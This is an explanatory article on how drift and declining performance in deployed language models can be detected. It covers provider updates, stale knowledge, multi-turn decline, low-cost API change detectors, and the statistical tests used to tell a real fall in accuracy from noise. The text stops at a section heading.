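# Can AI models detect outdated knowledge and declining performance in other models, and in themselves?

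## What does it mean for a deployed model to drift or degrade?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Most people who use an LLM don't run it themselves but send requests over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The served model is the trained network, its settings and the software around it, which together produce the answer. Businesses build products on served models and test them before launch, but those tests only measure the model as it is that day. Later the provider may alter the model, the facts it learned may go out of date, and its answers may get worse while reading as smoothly as before.

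Drift is any change over time in a deployed model's behaviour, or in how well that behaviour fits the world. Drift may be harmless or even welcome, but degradation is drift that makes answers worse by a stated standard, such as the share of exam questions the model gets right. A monitor is a system that repeatedly tests or observes a deployed model and raises an alarm when it finds a change. People cannot read millions of answers, so many monitors use a second language model for part of the work, and some rely on signals from the deployed model itself. How well either approach works depends a good deal on the kind of drift.

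### Four kinds of change

The simplest case is a change in the served model. A provider can replace the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), compress them to make the model cheaper to run, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation) or introduce a software fault. The name that customers use to reach the model can stay the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite three bugs that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model. Their own small trial produced a less clear example. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change in the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and LLM outputs vary between runs, so chance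 is also a good explanation.

The world can also change while the model stays the same. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the latest date that its training data represent, and the gap between what it learned and what is true now is called knowledge drift. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it names Wolf, although the governor by then was Shapiro. The paper defines a fact as drifted when a\*(φ, τ) ≠ a\*(φ, now), where a\*(φ, t) is the correct answer to question φ at time t and τ is the model's cutoff. It distinguishes these stale answers, which were once correct, from invented answers that were never correct. For example, when asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva, the same model gave a name that appears nowhere in the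 club's record of coaches.

A model's score can rise or fall with the age of the test questions. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted test questions by year and gave them to two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Scores were lower on recent years in a task about scientific citations, but higher on recent years in a set of news questions. The news questions stop in 2020, years before OpenAI released these models, so the knowledge cutoff can hardly explain the higher scores on recent years. When someone refreshes a monitor's questions every few months, the score can therefore change even if the model hasn't.

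Users may also start to ask different things. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that requests for help with writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages, while requests for information grew from 14% to 24%. After such a shift, a model that writes well but gets facts wrong would give worse answers on average, even if its weights hadn't changed. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested a version of this on real logged prompts. They tuned one copy of a small open model on prompts from the first few months and another on prompts up to the test month, then had GPT-4o pick the better answer. In one pairing, the copy tuned on earlier prompts lost 53% of comparisons and tied 15%. The models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and large general-purpose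 models may well suffer less.

Engineers have older names for these two cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) defines data drift as a change in the inputs and concept drift as a change in the right output for a given input. Knowledge drift is roughly the same as concept drift.

Finally, answers can get worse within a single long conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete questions and revealed them in pieces. In one question, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before it is told about the melting will get three, and models tend to rely on their early attempts even after they receive the missing fact. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was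 39% lower on average than when the whole question was given at once.

Accuracy can fall further in longer dialogues. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models track things like warehouse stock over 100 turns. With the full transcript, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, though the questions got no harder. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed more than 0.5 higher, so the models could still do the task. These models were older and mostly small, but stronger models can decline too. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 points between its first and second answers.

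Some results are more encouraging. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports at least one model that kept nearly all its single-question performance when it could look up documents. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that drift within a conversation can level off.

People use these terms loosely. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), for instance, groups silent provider updates, shifts in users' requests and overlong prompts together as model drift. Distinguishing these problems is useful because their remedies differ. For example, going back to last month's version of a model won't update a fact that changed last week.

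### What a monitor needs

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a safety test that finds bad answers 0.4% of the time in one month and 0.9% some months later. We can't tell from these two numbers alone whether the model has changed, since two runs of the same model may differ by that much.

A monitor therefore needs a baseline record of how the model behaved at a known time. It also needs repeated measurements, because any single answer is partly due to chance, and a rule set in advance for how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Kaplan adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference it finds is noise.

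The simplest thing to measure is how often behaviour differs at all. *RADE* (2026) defines this for two successive versions of a system as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where x is a request and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for it, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. A value of 0.08 means that 8% of requests now meet with a different type of outcome. It leaves open whether the new outcomes are better, and it misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, since both count as answering.

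The most solid basis for measuring quality is an answer key, a set of known correct answers. Most real requests have no key, so a monitor can instead use a judge, which is a language model that scores or labels another model's answers. It can also use a label-free signal, a measurement meant to track quality without a key, such as agreement among repeated answers to one question. Label-free signals are easy to collect, but they can mislead. In Şenol's dialogues, accuracy collapsed while agreement among repeated answers fell far less, and the answers' wording became more similar.

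Şenol also defines when an alarm counts as a detection. Suppose the model changes at time c and the monitor raises its first alarm at time τ. If τ is before c, the alarm is false. If τ is at or after c and within a set window (33 turns in that study), the alarm counts as a detection, and the detection delay is τ − c. Şenol sets the alarm threshold using data in which nothing changed, with the most sensitive setting that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. The false-alarm rate is how often a monitor reports a change when there is none. Power is the probability that the monitor detects a change of a given size. With the same amount of testing, a stricter limit on false alarms reduces power. A report of "no change" means little unless we know how large a change the monitor could have missed.

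Detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen case where its target is present higher than a randomly chosen case where it is absent. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, Elbadry and colleagues report 0.83 to 0.95 for a detector of outdated facts that reads a model's internal activity. They report results close to chance, 0.49 to 0.57, for methods designed to catch uncertainty or error.

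### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. These versions were dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so it is a mistake to cite the study as a case of silent change, as some later papers do.

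Two results made the news. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. A co-author also wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that GPT-4's success rate at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

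Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study gave no evidence of lost capability, and that people who thought it did were confusing capability with behaviour. Capability is what a model can do, and it comes mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training. Behaviour is what the model does with a particular prompt, and providers adjust it regularly with cheaper fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June model had added text around its programs and that nobody had checked the programs themselves. They also noted that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would get full marks. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite", so neither was really checking for divisors.

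The critics were right about the code. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, relayed a re-scoring in which 35 of the 50 June programs passed after cleanup, compared with 26 in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their paper, adding composite numbers and more tasks, and scoring the code with and without cleanup. The table gives GPT-4's results from the revised paper, except for the primes-only row, which uses the earlier figure from VentureBeat.

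| GPT-4's result | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed without the added text | 52% | 70% |
| Correct on primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Correct on primes and composites | 84% | 51% |
| Exact answers from a Wikipedia search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Correct on US medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

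The added text was mostly a pair of marks that tell a chat window to display the lines between them as code. A person reading the screen would barely notice them, but a program that runs the output directly as code would crash. Formatting may also explain much of the search agent's improvement. In at least one case, the March model found the right answer but ignored the format that the surrounding software expected, so the software returned an error.

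The prime-number dispute was not fully resolved. On an even mix of primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the June score of 51% fits what Narayanan and Kapoor found, but the March score of 84% does not. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with any factor below 30, which removes easy cases such as even numbers and may explain the mismatch. Accuracy still fell on the revised test, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the fall to the June model often answering immediately when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On a separate counting task, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy by 56.6 points in March and 3.2 points in June.

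### Change, decline and cause

A monitor's alarm can stand for three separate claims, and the 2023 study supports them to very different degrees.

GPT-3.5's answers to survey questions changed between March and June by more than random variation can plausibly explain. The June version gave a different opinion from the March version on 27% of questions, whereas asking the same version twice produced different opinions on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). Many answers can also change without a similarly large drop in the overall score. GPT-4's medical exam score fell by about four points while 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version fixed some old mistakes and made new ones.

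Whether the model got worse depends on the standard used to judge it. The June version of GPT-4 was much worse than the March version for a company that ran its code automatically, but better for a programmer who copied the code by hand. A model that declines to give political opinions is less useful to a pollster but perhaps better for everyone else. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

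The cause is the hardest of the three to establish from outside. Stripping the extra text from the programs showed why they had stopped running, but not why the June model added the text. Zou told Fortune (2023) that "we don't actually know how the model itself" or its training data had changed. Chishti and colleagues list the usual candidates as new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system and ordinary randomness. Repeated testing can rule out randomness, but an outsider generally needs the provider's records to choose among the others.

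## Can an outside monitor tell that the model behind a service has changed?

An outside monitor can often detect a change in the model for as little as a few cents a year. If the model is the same as last month, the same prompt should produce the same mix of answers. A statistical test can check this, and the monitor doesn't need to know whether any answer is right.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write the question as a choice between two hypotheses:

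H₀: θ₀ = θ₁ and H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁

θ₀ is the model's parameters (its weights) when monitoring begins, and θ₁ is its weights at a later check. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that nothing has changed. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they compare outputs from the two dates. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, something in the served model has changed, though not necessarily the weights. If the outputs look alike, the model may still have changed in a way these prompts don't reveal.

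Cost matters a lot because a monitor has to keep running. The DailyBench project, which ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

### Comparing samples of text

The most direct approach is to collect text on two dates and compare it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use 25 prompts, each of which asks the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia in one of five languages. The monitor collects about ten continuations per prompt on each date, each up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). For any two continuations of the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token. Call that count k. The distance between the two dates is then

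average k within the first date + average k within the second date − 2 × average k across the dates.

Suppose two March continuations match at 12 positions on average, two June continuations also match at 12, and a March and a June continuation match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

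To see how large a distance chance alone can produce, the monitor pools all the continuations, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, about one check in twenty will give a false alarm when the model hasn't changed. That is fine for a single audit, but a monitor that checked every hour would raise a false alarm most days.

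In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through a small training set, even when that set was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A monitor may therefore not need to guess the subject of the fine-tuning data.

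They then tested 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. The endpoints served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 endpoints produced text that differed from the output of Meta's published weights. A provider could have served the same altered version from the first day, so this result doesn't show that any endpoint changed over time. To test for drift, a monitor would compare an endpoint's current output with its earlier output.

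Anyone with the hardware can keep a copy of an open model as a reference that doesn't change. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues in which the auditor looks up where each of the service's tokens ranks in the local copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. This test doesn't work for closed models, because outsiders can't keep a copy.

Comparing text is far cheaper when the answers are short. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The audit is meant to catch relays, which resell access to other companies' models and may secretly substitute a cheaper one. It takes 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced,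 including the recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For those four, it reached the right decision in more than 99.5% of trials. But the swaps it tested replaced one whole model with another, which is much easier to detect than a small update.

### Tracking the log probability of one token

A single output token contains little information about the model. But the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method for detecting model changes uses these log probabilities.

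The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. It does this repeatedly on each date. For every candidate token i it averages the log probability on the first date, a_i, and on the second, b_i. The test statistic is the average gap,

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where n is the number of different candidates seen. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. Random splits of the pooled replies then give a p-value, as in the text test.

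The prompt "x" is enough to detect a change, presumably because fine-tuning or compression typically alters all of a model's weights and so slightly affects its responses to almost any prompt. Longer prompts, up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, the team built a benchmark called TinyChange, which consists of 58 altered versions of an open model, ranging from barely changed to severely damaged. Some versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps on real chat conversations, either in full or with LoRA, a technique that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the weights. Others had some of their weights deleted or random noise added to them. The team did this for five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 altered versions. They ran 1,000 null tests comparing each original model with itself, and 1,000 tests comparing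 each altered version with its original.

They compared log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a small exam of 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. On the exam, the monitor looks for changes in accuracy on each question. The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
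| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the difference in AUROC is less impressive than the more than two-thousandfold difference in cost. Model Equality Testing looks much worse here than in its own paper mostly because TinyChange includes far subtler changes.

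The averages don't show some large differences in sensitivity between the methods. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions detected a change only when about 6% were deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Every method had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, probably because it changes the weights less. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than one full step. All of these models are small by commercial standards. Outsiders can't make controlled edits to a commercial model, so it's an assumption that log-probability tracking is equally sensitive there.

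### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Each query cost so little that Chauvin and colleagues could track 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses.

Nobody had a list of true changes to check against, so they chose a strict rule. Every hour they computed S between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before those. They recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The fixed threshold filters out small shifts, and the relative one prevents false alarms from endpoints that are always noisy. This rule will miss small changes, and probably gradual ones too, because it compares each day with the one before.

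It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The total is slightly higher than the number of separate events, because two changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model.

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open models, but Azure, OpenAI and xAI account for about a quarter of the total tracking time and only three of the changes. Public weights fix what the model should be, but each host still chooses its own hardware, software and level of compression.

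The providers didn't confirm any of the 37 suspected changes. In June and July 2025 the team wrote to some of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Most of the 37 were probably real changes of some kind, because jumps of 12 standard deviations are hard to attribute to chance, and in some cases the plotted log probabilities shift abruptly and stay at the new level. But without confirmation, the study can't provide a false-alarm rate for live services.

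### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Several of the same researchers therefore developed a second method, B3IT, which needs only the output token. For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of token. If two candidates' scores differ by d and the temperature is τ, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

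1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)).

When two tokens' scores differ by 0.1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. At a temperature of 0.01, it picks that token 99.995% of the time. A tiny shift in the scores of two tied tokens can therefore make one of them a near certainty at a very low temperature. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is already well ahead, the same shift has no visible effect.

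The paper proves a general version of this. For a small change to the weights in direction h, the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ(JᵀΣJ)h,

where J describes how the token scores respond to the weights and Σ describes how much the model's choice of token varies. As τ approaches zero, 1/τ² grows without limit. If one token leads, Σ shrinks even faster, the ratio goes to zero, and no test on that prompt can detect a small change. If two or more tokens tie, Σ doesn't vanish, so the ratio goes to infinity for almost any direction of change.

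Exact ties should be extremely rare, but they occur in practice because computers round numbers and the scores fluctuate slightly between identical requests. To find them, the monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference.

The experiments measure how far the tokens' shares of the samples have moved between two dates, averaged over five prompts. On this scale, going from an even split between two tokens to a single token counts as 0.5. In theory, the monitor could instead raise an alarm whenever a token appeared on one date and never on the other, but later checks use only three samples per prompt. When two tokens are equally likely, all three samples are the same token a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed.

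On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing tuned for low temperature reached only 0.61 at about the same cost, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. So B3IT comes close to log-probability tracking without needing log probabilities.

The team found at least one nearly tied prompt on 78% of 131 live endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the measure stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this standard. The change at one of them matches a public changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on January 29, 2026. This match is good evidence that the method works, but the change was disclosed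 and is about the easiest kind to detect. The researchers suggest that two more changes, at other companies, may be related to a similar redirection that Together announced six days earlier, but that is closer to a guess.

### Noise, hidden outputs and harmless changes

Providers usually process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. They may also send requests to different types of chip. Both affect the output even when the model's weights haven't changed, and some services are much noisier than others. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) followed one open model, Kimi K2, at several providers. Its system sends 800 short requests every few hours, compares the answers with a baseline, and combines the evidence using a method that accounts for repeated checking. In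 November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint registered a change, so that endpoint is better described as unstable. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which created the model, registered no changes. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measures differences within a period separately from drift between runs, and finds that the two measures can rank the same services in different orders.

Leshin and colleagues also obtained one of the few confirmations from a provider that a detected change was real. In December 2025 their system correctly flagged a change at Parasail, although nobody had deliberately updated the model. The company replied that a machine had failed and it had switched to another hardware supplier.

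Changing a model's settings can also make it look like a different model. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona or a long irrelevant context, their audit rejected it as a different model every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust to minor changes and passed the audit at least 69% of the time.

Monitors also depend on access that can become more restricted. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token queries there, though not on OpenAI's own service. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the monitor never saw the first token. This problem could grow as more models reason before they answer. A provider that wanted to avoid detection could also learn to recognise the queries, because hourly requests containing only the letter "x" are unusual.

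The biggest limit is that a detected change can be an improvement, a decline or neither. In one of the 37 suspected cases, the tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a cosmetic change to how it splits up text. Gao and colleagues found that larger distances between endpoints went with larger gaps in accuracy on programming problems, but the relationship was only moderate, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in those gaps (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart because both models failed in different ways, one with incorrect code and the other with gibberish. Even a perfect relationship wouldn't have shown which endpoint was better, because the comparison ignored the direction of the gap. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first alarm that can trigger a more expensive test of whether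 accuracy fell.

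## How much testing does it take to tell a decline from noise?

Detecting a two-point fall in accuracy takes roughly a thousand questions if the monitor asks both versions of the model the same ones, and several times as many if it doesn't. These figures apply to tasks that can be scored without a judge, such as maths problems with an answer key or programs that must pass a set of tests. Scoring answers this way also shows whether the model got better or worse, which the cheap change detectors can't do.

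### Asking both versions the same questions

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 questions in March and 78% on 1,000 different questions in June. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is

√(0.80 × 0.20/1000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1000) ≈ 1.8 points.

A gap of two points or more would therefore arise about 27% of the time even if the model hadn't changed. Part of this noise comes from the choice of questions, because the June set may have been harder. Asking both versions the same questions removes most of that part. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that this reduces the noise more when the two versions tend to get the same questions right and wrong, as two versions of one model usually do.

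The statistician Quinn McNemar worked out the right test for this situation in 1947. Suppose in our example both versions get the same 760 questions right and the same 180 wrong. The June version loses 40 questions that the March version got right, and gains 20 that the March version got wrong. The 940 questions with the same result both times add equally to both scores and can't explain the difference, so the test uses only the 60 questions whose result changed.

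If the two versions are equally accurate overall, a flipped question is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The number of losses then behaves like the number of heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin, which averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3.9. Forty losses is 2.6 standard deviations too many. With b losses and c gains, McNemar's statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 ≈ 6.7,

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. An exact calculation from the coin tosses gives 0.013, or 0.007 if the monitor only looks for declines. The scores are the same as before, but pairing has cut the p-value from 0.27 to about 0.01.

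### Choosing the number of questions

Miller gives a formula for planning a test in advance. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where δ is the fall to be detected and v is the variance of the difference in score on one question. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. If the versions answer different questions, v is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.33, and each version needs about 6,500 questions. If they answer the same questions, v is the share lost plus the share gained, minus δ². With 4% lost and 2% gained, that is about 0.06, and 1,170 questions are enough.

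The saving depends on how many answers flip. All the rows below describe the same fall from 80% to 78%.

| Lost | Gained | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 385 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,170 |
| 7% | 5% | 2,350 |
| 17.6% | 15.6% | 6,500 |

In the last row the two versions' successes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help at all.

The same formula can be solved for the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a test would detect with a stated power. If 6% of answers flip, the minimum is about 2.2 points with 1,000 questions and nearly five points with 200. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many questions, so a one-point fall takes about 4,700.

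A monitor that is short of questions can ask each one several times and average the scores, which reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing or averaging, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. With either method the threshold is 8 points, and with both it is 2 to 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

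Repeated answers don't count as extra questions, though. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that answers identically every time. Rerunning the exam adds no information, but the p-value shrinks towards zero if the analyst counts each run as new questions. Related questions cause a milder version of this problem. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. For this reason, Kaplan treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit.

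### The smallest declines found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon applied McNemar's test to compressed models, most of which store their numbers with fewer bits. People who publish such models usually report only the average scores before and after compression. Kübler's team tested 13 compressed versions of four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on up to six benchmarks containing 25,282 questions in total. They looked only for declines, so their p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses, where b is the number of questions only the original model answered correctly and c is the number only the compressed model answered correctly.

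The team used three tests to combine the results from the six benchmarks. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains across all the questions. It works best when the decline is spread evenly, but a large unaffected benchmark can hide a decline in a small one. The max-drop test therefore takes the benchmark with the most striking decline and uses simulated coin tosses to see how often the worst of six would look that bad by chance. Fisher's method combines the six p-values and falls between the other two. The team counted a version as degraded if any of the three tests gave a p-value below 5%.

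They also ran null tests, in which they kept the weights the same and either changed the hardware or serving software or reran the same command. Rounding errors caused between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers to flip between right and wrong, even at a temperature of zero. None of these runs counted as degraded.

Eight of the 13 compressed versions did. The table shows a selection. The cache stores intermediate results that the model reuses as it writes.

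| Version | Fall in accuracy (points) | Answers flipped | Pooled p | Max-drop p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0009 |
| Mistral 24B, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

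The paper's headline is that the method can detect a fall of 0.3 points. I'd put the figure

 nearer 0.6. With 13 versions under test, a few p-values between 1% and 5% can easily turn up by chance, and neither of the two smallest declines in the table would survive a standard correction for the number of versions. By the planning formula, the 70-billion-parameter model's exam of 20,282 questions had a minimum detectable drift of about 0.36 points, so catching a fall of 0.29 also took some luck.

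Simple rules of thumb did worse. Ignoring drops of less than two points would have missed every decline in the table. Raising an alarm when 5% of answers flip would have flagged an 8-bit version of Llama 8B that had not declined, since 1,095 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right.

The biggest drop was 39 points, in a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model. The team suspected a bug in the serving software because a spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop.

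Since only flips count, a monitor can save money by dropping questions that rarely flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 8B ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with a little randomness, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions produced. The score on the remaining questions no longer measures the model's general accuracy, but a monitor only needs to compare the original's score with the changed version's.

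### Noise from the test equipment

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, are harder to measure. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at real software repairs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation.

An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on the same command-line tasks under six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, partly because there were fewer crashes and partly because some solutions only work with plenty of memory. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time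 of day, though they didn't measure this formally.

Adding more questions won't fix this kind of error. If the June test runs on a smaller machine than the March test, McNemar's test may correctly detect a fall in scores that was caused by the machine, not the model. The monitor has to keep its equipment constant and spread its runs over several days.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If a monitor runs thirty independent daily tests on an unchanged model, the chance of at least one false alarm is

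1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Tests that all use the same March baseline aren't fully independent, so the true figure would be somewhat lower but still far above 5%. Farran's *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that such a monitor will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies these methods to judges. In its tests on two datasets, a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams without drift.

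If the monitor will run exactly thirty daily tests, it can keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5% by raising an alarm only when a test's p-value is below 0.17%. But detecting the same two-point fall then takes about 2,370 questions a day instead of 1,170, and the 5% limit covers only those thirty days. Because each test uses only one day's results, thirty slightly low scores in a row may also never trigger an alarm.

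CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1950s factory inspection that adds up small shortfalls. Suppose a model should pass 90% of test items. The monitor keeps a running total, adds 0.8 for each failure, subtracts 0.2 for each pass, and never lets the total go below zero. At a 90% pass rate the total tends to fall back to zero, while at 70% it climbs by 0.1 per item on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the total crosses a chosen threshold. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this family of methods for deployed models, with scores such as error rates for particular groups of users. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection, and a CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm at any threshold.

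### Evidence that the monitor can check at any time

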